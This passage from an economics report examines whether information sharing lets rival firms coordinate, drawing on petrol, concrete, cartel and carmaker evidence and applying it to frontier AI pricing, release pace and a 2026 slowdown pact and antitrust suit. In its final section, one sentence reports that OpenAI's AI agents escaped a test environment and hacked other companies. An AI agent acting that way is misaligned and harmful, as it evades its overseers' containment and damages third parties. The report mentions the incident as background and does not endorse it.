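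The authority expected more competition. But Informed Sources sent people to record Coles's prices by hand and passed them to the other four retailers, so those four could still see Coles's prices, while Coles could no longer see theirs nearly as well.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition weakened. In the 2023 version, they estimate that margins in Melbourne rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, both increases of roughly 50%.

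Their explanation is that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond to them quickly, so its rivals expect it to keep its price unchanged for a while. The two petrol stations from earlier show how this raises prices. When they choose at the same time, each charges $50 and makes $800 a day. Suppose instead that station 1 chooses first and station 2 sees its price before choosing. Station 1 charges $51.43, because it knows station 2 will respond to a higher price by charging more too, and station 2 charges $50.36. Station 1 then makes $804 a day and station 2 makes $829, so the station that can't see its rival's price raises its own price more but gains less.

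Melbourne followed this pattern. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's daily profits rose by 4% and its rivals' by 38% to 77%. In surveys of fewer than 200 people in the city, the share who usually bought their fuel at Coles fell from 44% in 2015 to 30% in 2017. Coles changed its prices much less often, while its rivals changed theirs as often as before.

The study has no real comparison group, because Coles had also left the platform in Sydney, where prices changed in the same way. Coles's prices also started to diverge in March, a month before its contract ended. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data early, but they don't know the terms of the contract. They disclose that two of the five authors had worked for the competition authority on the case and another for 7-Eleven, one of the retailers. The best evidence for their explanation is that Coles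 changed its prices less often, which a general rise in margins wouldn't have caused.

The result suggests that regulators should be careful about cutting off one firm while its rivals can still watch it. It doesn't show that the platform was good for drivers, because nobody knows what would have happened if the platform had closed altogether or if drivers had started using its data.

### How firms learn to coordinate

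Firms may not know at first how to use information about their rivals. In Perth, petrol stations had to tell the government their prices a day in advance. Luco cites research by Byrne and de Roos showing that the stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate effectively.

Software might make this faster. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that began using algorithms to set prices. According to the OECD, margins rose only in local markets where more than one competing station had done so. If the algorithms had just predicted demand better, a station should have gained even as the only one using them, so the pattern looks more like weaker competition. The stations didn't announce when they adopted the software, though, and the researchers had to infer it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices,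 which leaves some doubt about the result.

This happened in the same country where public prices had helped drivers a few years earlier. An algorithm can read public prices just as an app can, so a policy that lowers prices at first may not keep doing so.

American sugar refiners learned about one another by talking at weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association that operated from the late 1920s until 1936. Genesove and Mullin (2001) used notes from these meetings in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*. The Institute got refiners to do business on the same terms, which made price cuts easier to spot, but it didn't fix prices or output. At the meetings, refiners discussed how the rules applied to new situations and whether a suspicious deal was cheating. When some refiners cheated, the others retaliated only mildly, which the standard models don't predict.

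The notes are unusually good evidence of how firms use information, and they show that common rules can help firms monitor each other even if the rules don't mention a price. They can't show how much lower sugar prices would have been without the Institute.

In the Swedish Competition Authority volume, Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow describe a division of labour in 41 international cartels that the EU had fined. Senior managers met rarely, mainly to build trust and divide the profits. Less senior staff met more often to monitor compliance, and frequently exchanged written sales figures that others could check. Levenstein and Suslow infer that these exchanges were very valuable, because firms continued them despite the legal risk. But the sample includes only cartels that got caught, and cartels that kept written figures may have been easier to catch.

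### Experiments with communication

The effect of communication is hard to isolate in a real market, so economists also run experiments in which volunteers act as firms and earn money based on their profits.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had groups of two, four, six or eight "firms" compete on price, with and without a chat window. Chatting raised profits in groups of every size, but most in medium-sized ones. Pairs could often keep prices high without talking, and the largest groups found it difficult even when they could talk. Prices also stayed high after the experimenters switched the chat off. This fits the idea that firms may need to talk only once to start colluding and can then continue without talking.

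Collusion also depends on the type of message rivals can send. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014), Cooper and Kühn had pairs of players choose prices and then play a second game in which they could punish each other for cheating. Collusion increased at first and then broke down when players could send only a few standard messages, but it lasted when they could write freely. Explicit threats to punish cheating were especially effective at sustaining collusion.

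In *How communication makes the difference between a cartel and tacit collusion*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2023) used machine learning to sort chat messages into open proposals to fix prices and indirect hints. Players hinted more and proposed less when they could be fined for collusion. The OECD concludes from the study that indirect messages are typically less effective at sustaining collusion.

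These experiments have proper comparison groups, which most of the field studies lack. But the players were in simple markets that lasted an hour or two, with no lawyers, investors or new products. The experiments also tested conversation rather than the exchange of data, so they are stronger evidence for the risk of private talks between competitors than for the risk of published reports.

### Audience, detail and concentration

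The table compares the five field studies in which a policy or settlement changed what people could see.

| Market | Who gained or lost information | Level of detail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Sellers learned about secret discounts, and buyers could read the same figures | Each plant's prices, about three months old | Prices rose 19% |
| Chilean petrol | Sellers everywhere, and buyers where they used the website | Each station's current price | Margins rose 9% |
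| German petrol | Mostly buyers, since sellers already knew | Each station's current price | Prices fell 2–3% |
| Italian motorway petrol | Buyers | Prices at the next four stations | Margins fell 20% |
| Australian petrol | One seller lost its view of the others | Each station's current price | Margins rose about 50% |

Making information public is not enough to protect customers. Denmark and Chile both published their data, and customers then paid more on average. The outcome depends mainly on whether the information changes buyers' behavior more than sellers'. In Germany, sellers had little left to learn, and buyers had apps that made the data easy to use.

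The Swedish Competition Authority volume raises the possibility that even buyers who use the data can, in theory, have mixed effects on competition. If customers will switch for a small saving, each firm has more to gain by undercutting its rivals, but a price war would also cut profits more, so the threat of one is a stronger deterrent. The German and Italian results suggest that the incentive to undercut outweighed this deterrent in those markets.

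All five changes involved the prices of individual plants or stations, so they don't show whether sharing industry totals is safe. The idea that totals are less harmful still rests mainly on theory, and Awaya and Krishna's work has weakened it. The Danish case shows that three-month-old data can still do harm, at least when prices normally change little in that time.

The effect of concentration varies across these studies. In Germany, prices fell more where there were more rivals, but in Chile the number of nearby rivals made no clear difference. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, communication helped medium-sized groups most, because the smallest groups needed it less. This is worrying for an industry with around five leading firms, which may be too many to coordinate without communicating but few enough to do so if they talk.

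### From petrol to AI models

The OECD lists market conditions that make information sharing more dangerous or less, and frontier AI has some of both. It has few leading firms, and much of what each does is hidden from the others, so an exchange could reveal a lot. But coordination is harder because their products differ, demand is hard to predict and new competitors have been catching up.

The biggest difference between these markets and frontier AI is probably how fast the products change. Petrol stays the same from year to year, so stations in Perth could spend twelve years learning to coordinate its price. AI developers replace their models within months. Three-month-old concrete prices were still useful, but a rival's AI price from last quarter may apply to a model that customers no longer want. Developers might learn to coordinate faster than petrol stations did, particularly if they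 use software to set prices, but they would have to keep agreeing on terms for new products.

Price cuts are also harder to define. A developer can keep its price the same but offer a better model or let subscribers use the model more. Rivals who saw only the listed price would miss this, so a price exchange like the Australian one would be less useful to them.

AI customers have the same difficulty, because a low-priced model may be expensive to use if it takes several attempts to finish a task. Public tests of released models could therefore help them as the apps helped German drivers. Developers would learn relatively little from the results because they can already test each other's released models, much as German stations learned little from the database.

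These studies offer the least guidance on the information people most want developers to disclose. The field studies measured prices and margins, mostly over a few years. None measured whether firms released new products more slowly or made them safer after learning more about each other. A petrol station that sees its rival's price learns nothing about hazards that threaten them both, so the results can't show how developers would respond to that kind of information.

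The closest match is between Danish concrete and AI sold to large companies, because sellers in both markets can publish list prices and negotiate discounts in private. If an industry body or a regulator published what each developer's corporate customers actually paid, customers would learn that others had got a better deal, but developers would also learn which rivals were undercutting them. The Danish experience would be a good reason to worry about this, despite the difference in products.

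## Prices: does the frontier AI market allow coordination?

The OECD considers information exchange risky when a market has a few similar sellers, similar products, predictable demand, and high barriers to entry, and when rivals can't already see much of what the others are doing. Frontier AI has few leading sellers and is expensive to enter at the top, but it fits the other conditions less well.

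### How developers charge

Businesses mostly pay for AI models by the token, which is a word or part of one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models. It describes separate charges for the prompt, the model's answer, any reasoning before the answer, and parts of a prompt that the seller has stored from earlier requests.

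Customers and rivals can't work out what a job will cost from a price list alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives the June 2026 prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million tokens of prompt, $30 per million of answer and $0.50 per million of stored prompt. At those prices, a 20,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer costs 13 cents. If OpenAI has already stored 18,000 tokens of the prompt, the bill falls to about 5 cents. If the model first produces 4,000 tokens of reasoning, charged at the same rate as the answer, the bill rises by 12 cents.

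Consumers usually pay a monthly subscription that limits how much they can use a model. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charged about $20 a month for their standard plans. Two of them may have copied the first company's price, though the plans allowed different amounts of use. Large companies can negotiate private discounts from the list price.

List prices for the best-known models used to change very little. Demirer and colleagues found that in a typical week, prices changed for 0.9% of the usage of closed models, which only the developer and its chosen partners can offer. The figure was 10.5% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

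Stable prices can be a warning sign of collusion, because colluding firms may avoid price changes that the others could take for cheating. A more innocent explanation in this market is that developers often released a better model at the old one's price, so customers got more for their money. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

### The price cuts of 2026

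In the summer of 2026 list prices started falling too. The table combines Woolf's timeline with reports by the Chinese state broadcaster's finance channel, 央视财经 (CCTV Finance), in *多家美企密集宣布* (2026), and by Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80% and its mid-range one by 20% |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Cancels a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 |
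| Mid-August | Google | Launches Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price |
| Late August | OpenAI | Cuts another model by more than 20% |
| 22 September | OpenAI and Anthropic | Release cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other |

This looks like competition. OpenAI's chart, which Woolf reproduces, shows that without the 80% cut, OpenAI's cheapest model would have been worse value than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Analysts cited by CCTV Finance also thought open models had forced the American companies to respond.

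Falling AI prices are hard to read as a price war between colluding firms. In Green and Porter's model, such wars interrupt periods of high prices, but quality-adjusted AI prices had already been falling for more than two years.

Lower prices per token don't always mean lower bills. The OECD points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed fairly constant during 2025 because customers kept moving to better models.

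### How many sellers, and how similar?

The number of sellers depends on how we define the market. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%) together had almost 90% of sales to businesses at the end of 2025. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, which is not a neutral source because it has invested in Anthropic.

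Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which sums the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The three shares above give an HHI of at least 2,770, about what three or four equal firms would score.

Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the HHI fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized sellers to about five. But Demirer and colleagues find more concentration within particular uses. On OpenRouter, the HHI was between 3,000 and 5,000 for many uses, including programming, and close to 8,000 for translation. A company shopping for a coding model may therefore have fewer realistic choices than the overall figure suggests.

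Firms with similar costs can coordinate more easily because they tend to want similar prices. AI developers buy many of the same inputs. In 2023, Nvidia made 90% of the specialised chips that AI runs on, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market, according to figures cited by the OECD. If chips become more expensive, most developers' costs rise together, so they can more easily raise prices in step without suspecting each other.

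Frontier developers also share a need to recover their spending. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest American technology firms would spend $660 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025. Higher prices would help all developers with large investments to recover. But once a data centre is built, serving one more customer costs much less than the average cost per customer, so a developer with idle computing power is tempted to cut prices to fill it.

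Frontier AI developers differ more in their funding than in their spending. Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors and AI customers. Google could probably survive a longer price war, which would make its threat to start one more credible, but it also has less need for the high prices that coordination would bring.

### Close scores, different products

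Brookings describes the leading developers as "oligopolists producing commodity products". Similar test scores lend this some support. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot scored between 53 and 58 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Customers don't treat models as interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it mostly took business from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on rivals' models. They also estimate that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores. If the two were the same product, closed models would have lost nearly all their customers, but they still had about 75% of usage on OpenRouter in December 2025.

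These data come mostly from small software companies, and other events may have affected usage around a launch. The price gap is still hard to reconcile with the commodity view, unless many customers don't know about the cheaper models or don't trust them.

Differences between products make it harder to agree on prices. A price cut also wins fewer customers when products differ, so a firm gains less by cheating and loses less if its rivals retaliate. The overall effect on coordination is therefore theoretically ambiguous, though the OECD treats coordination as a greater risk when products are similar.

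### Agreeing on a moving price

A fall of nearly 80% in 27 months is about 6% a month. Developers that together held their price constant for a year would then be charging about twice what the trend implies. To coordinate for long, they would need to agree on how fast prices should fall and what each improvement is worth.

Models are also replaced quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, but none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. The OECD likewise finds that a developer offers some of the best quality for the price for only a few months at a time.

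Rapid growth favours restraint, because a developer that starts a price war today puts larger future profits at risk. But growth also makes cheating harder to detect. A developer whose sales rise by 20% in a quarter may not realise that they would have risen by 25% without a rival's secret discounts.

### The competitors just behind

Few new companies have entered at the top. Demirer and colleagues count ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter, unchanged from April to December 2025. By December there were 75 developers of open-weight models. The OECD's wider count of companies making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

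Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give similar or slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking skill. All of these measures compare models that the public can use, but as Raschka points out, a developer may have had a better one internally for some time.

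The most capable open-weight models are no longer always cheaper than the leading closed models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison. The 90% discount in the 2025 data is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a customer now saves by switching from the leading closed models.

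A shortage of computing power can also limit a low-priced rival. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it couldn't meet demand. But once Moonshot releases a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models with at least ten sellers each. If one seller of a popular open-weight model runs out of capacity, customers can go to another, whereas a closed developer in that position has to turn them away.

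### What rivals can already see

Anyone can monitor list prices. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded the prices of 374 paid models every day that month and counted 252 changes, only ten of them on closed models. A developer that cuts its list price should expect its rivals to know by the next day.

Selling models through cloud companies doesn't make it harder for developers to coordinate prices. Amazon and Google both sell access to Anthropic's models, but Demirer and colleagues found that cloud companies nearly always charge the developer's price for a closed model, typically because their contracts require it. Rivals therefore usually have only one price to watch for each model. If each cloud company could set its own price, rivals would have to watch several, and the cloud companies might undercut one another.

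Some cloud companies can see much more than prices. The Microsoft data in the same study record each business customer's daily use of each model, including models made by OpenAI and xAI. Google competes with Anthropic but also sells Anthropic's models, and presumably has similar records for them. Contracts or internal rules may keep these records from Google's pricing staff. If they don't, Google already knows more about some of Anthropic's sales than a typical safety report would reveal.

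But a developer has many ways to cut its price without changing the list.

| Where a price cut can hide | What the customer gets | How rivals might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Private contracts | Money off the list price, or free credits | A customer shows the offer to another seller |
| Usage limits | More work for the same subscription | They subscribe and test the limits |
| Fewer tokens per task | A lower bill at the same list price | Public tests report the cost of a task |
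| Speed and quality | Faster or more accurate answers | Repeated testing |
| Bundles | AI included with other software or cloud services | Often they can't, because the AI has no separate price |

A developer can hide a price cut most easily in a private contract or a bundle, because the public product stays the same. Generous usage limits are easier to discover, since thousands of subscribers will notice them.

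Testing a rival's product can be difficult. Brookings reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. A developer that loses access can still read independent testers' results, but those testers may not measure what it most wants to know.

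List prices still matter when discounts are secret. The OECD describes 2019 work by Harrington and Lixin Ye in which firms coordinate only on list prices, and customers who negotiate still pay more. A high list price can lead a buyer, such as a bank, to believe that AI has become more expensive to provide and to settle for a smaller discount.

The OECD suggests that customers' AI agents could in future compare sellers and negotiate privately, so each seller would know less about what its rivals charge.

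### What safety disclosures would add

Developers disclose compute and capability figures mainly so that others can judge the risks. Rivals might use the same figures to estimate a developer's costs or the quality of its next product.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values the model learns) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Producing one token for a customer takes about 2 × N operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, N counts only those.

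A rival that knows only how many operations a developer used to train a model can't tell much about the developer's cost of serving customers. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations has 2 trillion parameters if it was trained on 50 trillion tokens, but 500 billion if it was trained on 200 trillion, and the smaller model costs only about a quarter as much to run. To estimate the cost, the rival also needs to know the amount of training data, the chips and how efficiently the developer uses them.

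Du's estimate implies that a model that costs twice as much to train sells for about 35% more. But once the model is on sale, rivals can look up its price, so they don't need to predict it from its training cost.

Capability scores are weak evidence about prices. Demirer and colleagues found that one extra point on Artificial Analysis's index was associated with a price about 4% higher, but the score alone explained only 10% of the variation in price between models. Rivals already have such scores for released models.

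Results for unreleased models are more sensitive. A developer that learns its rival will soon have a much better coding model might offer its own customers discounts for signing long contracts now. That would be competitive and might benefit customers. But if several developers regularly showed each other such results, they could work out who would lead each part of the market and avoid competing for it. Results that reveal a launch date could also affect how quickly developers release models.

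A developer's current use of its computing power may reveal more than training totals or scores. Suppose three developers charge high prices and one is considering undercutting the others. If it knows that both rivals have no spare capacity, it knows they can't easily respond by taking its customers. If it knows they have plenty, it may decide not to cut its prices. The OECD considers information about capacity use at least as sensitive as information about prices in markets where firms compete on capacity.

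An outside evaluator can check how much computing power a developer uses for research without revealing to rivals what share serves customers. Most other safety disclosures probably add little to the pricing information developers already have.

### Would higher prices last?

Suppose the three leading developers charge $10 for a job that costs them $4 in computing power, and all raise the price to $12. They then earn $8 a job instead of $6, so the increase raises their profit if they lose less than a quarter of their sales.

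Customers might not cut their use of AI by much if they couldn't switch to another developer. Demirer and colleagues studied companies that sell access to the same open-weight models, and found that a 10% price rise reduces a seller's usage by about 11%. Some of that usage presumably moves to other sellers of the same model, so total usage should fall by less. This is a short-run estimate for open-weight models only, but it suggests that developers would have a lot to gain from raising prices together if customers couldn't switch to developers outside the agreement.

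Start-ups would be among the first to leave. Brookings quotes an investor who estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking his firm's money was using a Chinese open-source model. Many customers on OpenRouter will also switch models for a better deal. The share of open-weight models there rose from about 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, then fell back to 25% by December as customers took up a cheap closed model from xAI.

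Large companies hardly use Chinese models for their in-house software, according to Brookings, so cheap rivals protect them less from coordinated prices. They can push for secret discounts instead. Customers who don't want an open-weight model and are too small to negotiate, such as ordinary subscribers and some medium-sized businesses, would probably find coordinated prices hardest to avoid.

Rapid turnover is also an obstacle, but it doesn't rule out coordination on list prices. Under the earlier condition on detection lags, three identical firms could still coordinate if a new model had a 25% chance of ending their arrangement each month, as long as they noticed cheating within about six weeks. They can see a list price cut in a day, though a private discount in a year-long contract might stay hidden for much longer.

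A shortage of computing power could limit both undercutting a coordinated price and punishing whoever does it, since a developer can win only as many customers as it can serve. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) suggests that such limits may stop one company from capturing the market. When every leading developer is short of chips, prices can stay high without coordination because none has much reason to cut them. An economist would need to rule out such a shortage before taking high prices as a sign of collusion.

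Market-wide price coordination looks unlikely at the moment. The leading developers could monitor each other's list prices, but they would have trouble agreeing on prices for products that keep changing, and many customers could switch to other suppliers. The risk is greater in narrower markets, such as top coding models for businesses that won't use Chinese ones. It would also grow if progress slowed or the makers of the best open-weight models stopped releasing them.

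### Sharing information to stop copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone violates a developer's terms of service by collecting its model's answers to train a competing model. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports. This sharing could affect competition from cheaper models.

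Distillation is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. A copier might send many difficult questions to a leading model and train its own model to give similar answers. If it spreads the questions across three developers and many accounts, each developer sees only part of the pattern. By sharing what they see, the developers can catch copying that none of them would have noticed alone.

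This exchange doesn't need to include prices or future plans, so it is of little use for policing a cartel. Its effect on competition would come from slowing imitators. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and can charge $10 for a job until a cheaper rival catches up, then $5. If the rival takes three months to catch up, the average price is $7.50. If better defences delay the rival by another month, the average rises to about $8.33, even though the leading developers compete as hard as before.

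Customers may still gain in the long run, because a developer that expects others to copy its work immediately has less reason to pay for the research. This is also the usual argument for patents, but governments limit how long a patent lasts and what it covers. In AI, the companies that benefit from less imitation also decide what counts as improper copying, and their terms of service go well beyond banning distillation. Anthropic's terms, which Brookings quotes, forbid customers from using its models "to build a competing product or service".

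The imitators don't seem to have slowed down so far. In Raschka's data, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July 2026, a few months after Bloomberg Law reported the exchange. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public in November. Two models are too few to measure the effect, and the gap might have shrunk more without the exchange. Nobody outside these companies knows how much Moonshot relied on distillation, if at all.

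How the companies use shared information matters as much as what they share. Evidence of a particular attack, such as a group of fake accounts, helps each developer protect itself. A shared list of companies to refuse would be more dangerous. If Anthropic now cuts off a start-up for competing with Claude, the start-up can turn to OpenAI or Google. If all three refused it, the start-up would have to rely on weaker or open-weight models, and the three would have one fewer competitor. Bloomberg Law doesn't report that they have done this. An outside auditor could check that they still decide separately which customers to serve when they share evidence of copying.

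## Release pace: coordinated delay or independent caution?

Firms that can't easily coordinate on prices may still compete less by improving their products more slowly. This saves them money but makes their customers wait longer for better products.

### How going slower can pay

Suppose two AI developers each earn $10 billion a year from their current models, and training the next generation would cost each $4 billion. If both train it, they still split the market equally and competition keeps them from raising prices, so each keeps $6 billion. If only one trains it, that developer takes $6 billion of business from the other. The table shows what a developer makes in a year, in billions of dollars.

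| | The other trains | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| It trains | 6 | 12 |
| It waits | 4 | 10 |

Each developer does better by training, whatever the other does, so both train and make $6 billion. If both held off for a year, each would make $10 billion, and their customers would pay the same prices for older models.

Suppose the new models would have been worth $20 billion to customers that year. Waiting saves the developers $8 billion but costs customers $20 billion, so society loses. If the models would have been worth only $5 billion, developers would have spent more to release them than customers gained. Competition can make progress too fast even when the models pose no danger, because part of what a developer earns by launching first comes from its rival's lost sales.

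In 1962, Kenneth Arrow described another reason for a company to take its time. A better product partly replaces one that already makes money, so an established seller gains less from it than a newcomer would. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took business from Anthropic's own earlier model. A developer whose new models mostly replace its own older ones has little reason to hurry unless its rivals are hurrying too.

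For customers, a slower release pace works much like a price rise. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI prices has been falling by about 6% a month. If it fell by 3% a month instead, after a year customers would be paying about 46% more for the same quality than if the 6% decline had continued, even if no list price had gone up. Developers control only part of the decline, since cheaper chips and imitators also bring the index down.

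### Harder to watch than a price

Pace is in some ways easier to coordinate than price. Developers launch only a few major models a year, and launches are public. "No new training run before January" is also a much clearer rule than any price formula for products that keep changing.

Training takes months, and rivals can't see it before the launch. A developer that secretly breaks a joint delay therefore builds a lead before its rival finds out, as with the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the rival learns of a six-month training run only at the launch, it is six months behind.

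The earlier condition, dᵀ ≥ g / (g + l), sets the longest lead a secret run can give before the joint delay breaks down. In the example, a developer with the only new model makes $12 billion a year instead of $10 billion, so the gain *g* is $2 billion. Once the other catches up and both race, it makes $6 billion instead of $10 billion, so the loss *l* is $4 billion. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, the longest lead is about ten months.

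The limit depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. If the only new model would win $9 billion of business instead of $6 billion, *g* rises to $5 billion and the limit drops to about five and a half months, so a secret six-month run would be profitable. If an outside evaluator reported every new run within a month, the delay would hold in either case.

The threat of retaliation may also fail to deter at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. If so, a one-month lead might grow, and a developer that expects to stay ahead permanently won't fear the race that follows.

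Competitors outside the arrangement also limit how long a coordinated delay can last. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so developers who delayed just for profit would want to release before it caught up. A long delay would therefore be hard to explain by profit alone.

### Two cases from the car industry

Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have each accused carmakers of jointly holding back technology for cleaner exhaust.

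In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing smog-reducing devices. A 1955 agreement let them use each other's patents on these devices for free. According to the complaint, they also agreed to install new devices only on a common date.

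In 1964 the carmakers told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers fitted their own devices in time. They settled the federal case in October 1969 without admitting anything. The consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement, banned them from agreeing to delay, let other firms use the patents without paying royalties, and restricted exchanges of confidential information about the devices.

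Drivers benefit very little from their own car's cleaner exhaust, so a carmaker couldn't win many customers by fitting a pollution-control device early. The companies' bigger risk was that one of them would show regulators that a device worked, because the state could then require it on every car. Sharing patents for free reduced that risk, since no company could get ahead of the others by inventing a better device. In Gan's model, AI developers slow down for a similar reason when they all publish their capability findings at once. Slower progress reduces the danger in that model, whereas slower progress on pollution control left Los Angeles with more smog.

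In a more recent case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021. Daimler also took part but paid nothing, because it had revealed the scheme. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. Each could then be confident that the others wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

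A larger tank costs money and takes up space, so each company preferred a small one as long as no rival was selling a cleaner car. The Commission did not object to some of the cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank and common quality standards for the liquid. In AI, a common format for incident reports would resemble the filler neck, and an agreement on how capable the next model may be would resemble the tank size.

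Both cases ended in settlements, so neither shows how much sooner cleaner cars would have arrived. They still show that rivals can delay a technology for years without fixing a price. But AI developers have proposed delaying technology that might endanger the public, whereas the technology the carmakers delayed would have protected it, so the closest match in AI would be an agreement to hold back a safety fix.

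### From the July statement to the November delay

The proposals for a slowdown came from the AI companies themselves. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In the essay making that call, quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and warned that stopping alone would mainly change which developer led.

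On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reports.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among them. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". As Nolan points out, it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the companies' leaders were involved as well as their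 staff.

In an essay that followed on Saturday 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to provide immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For the second step, Amodei wanted the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, Fortune reports.

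Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would probably sell fewer chips in a slower race, had objected. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised to bring evaluators into OpenAI too.

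Reports differ on the date of Altman's reply. Fortune also puts Altman's agreement on 12 September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. Altman most likely replied twice, expressing general support on the 12th and making the remark about the exemption on the 14th. The day after that remark, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

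On 18 September four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. Stan notes that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption. The September reports cover only the filing. Class actions like this usually spend months on early motions, so a ruling by December on whether the companies had an agreement would be surprising.

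On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. Law360 reported that by early October the administration had dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging".

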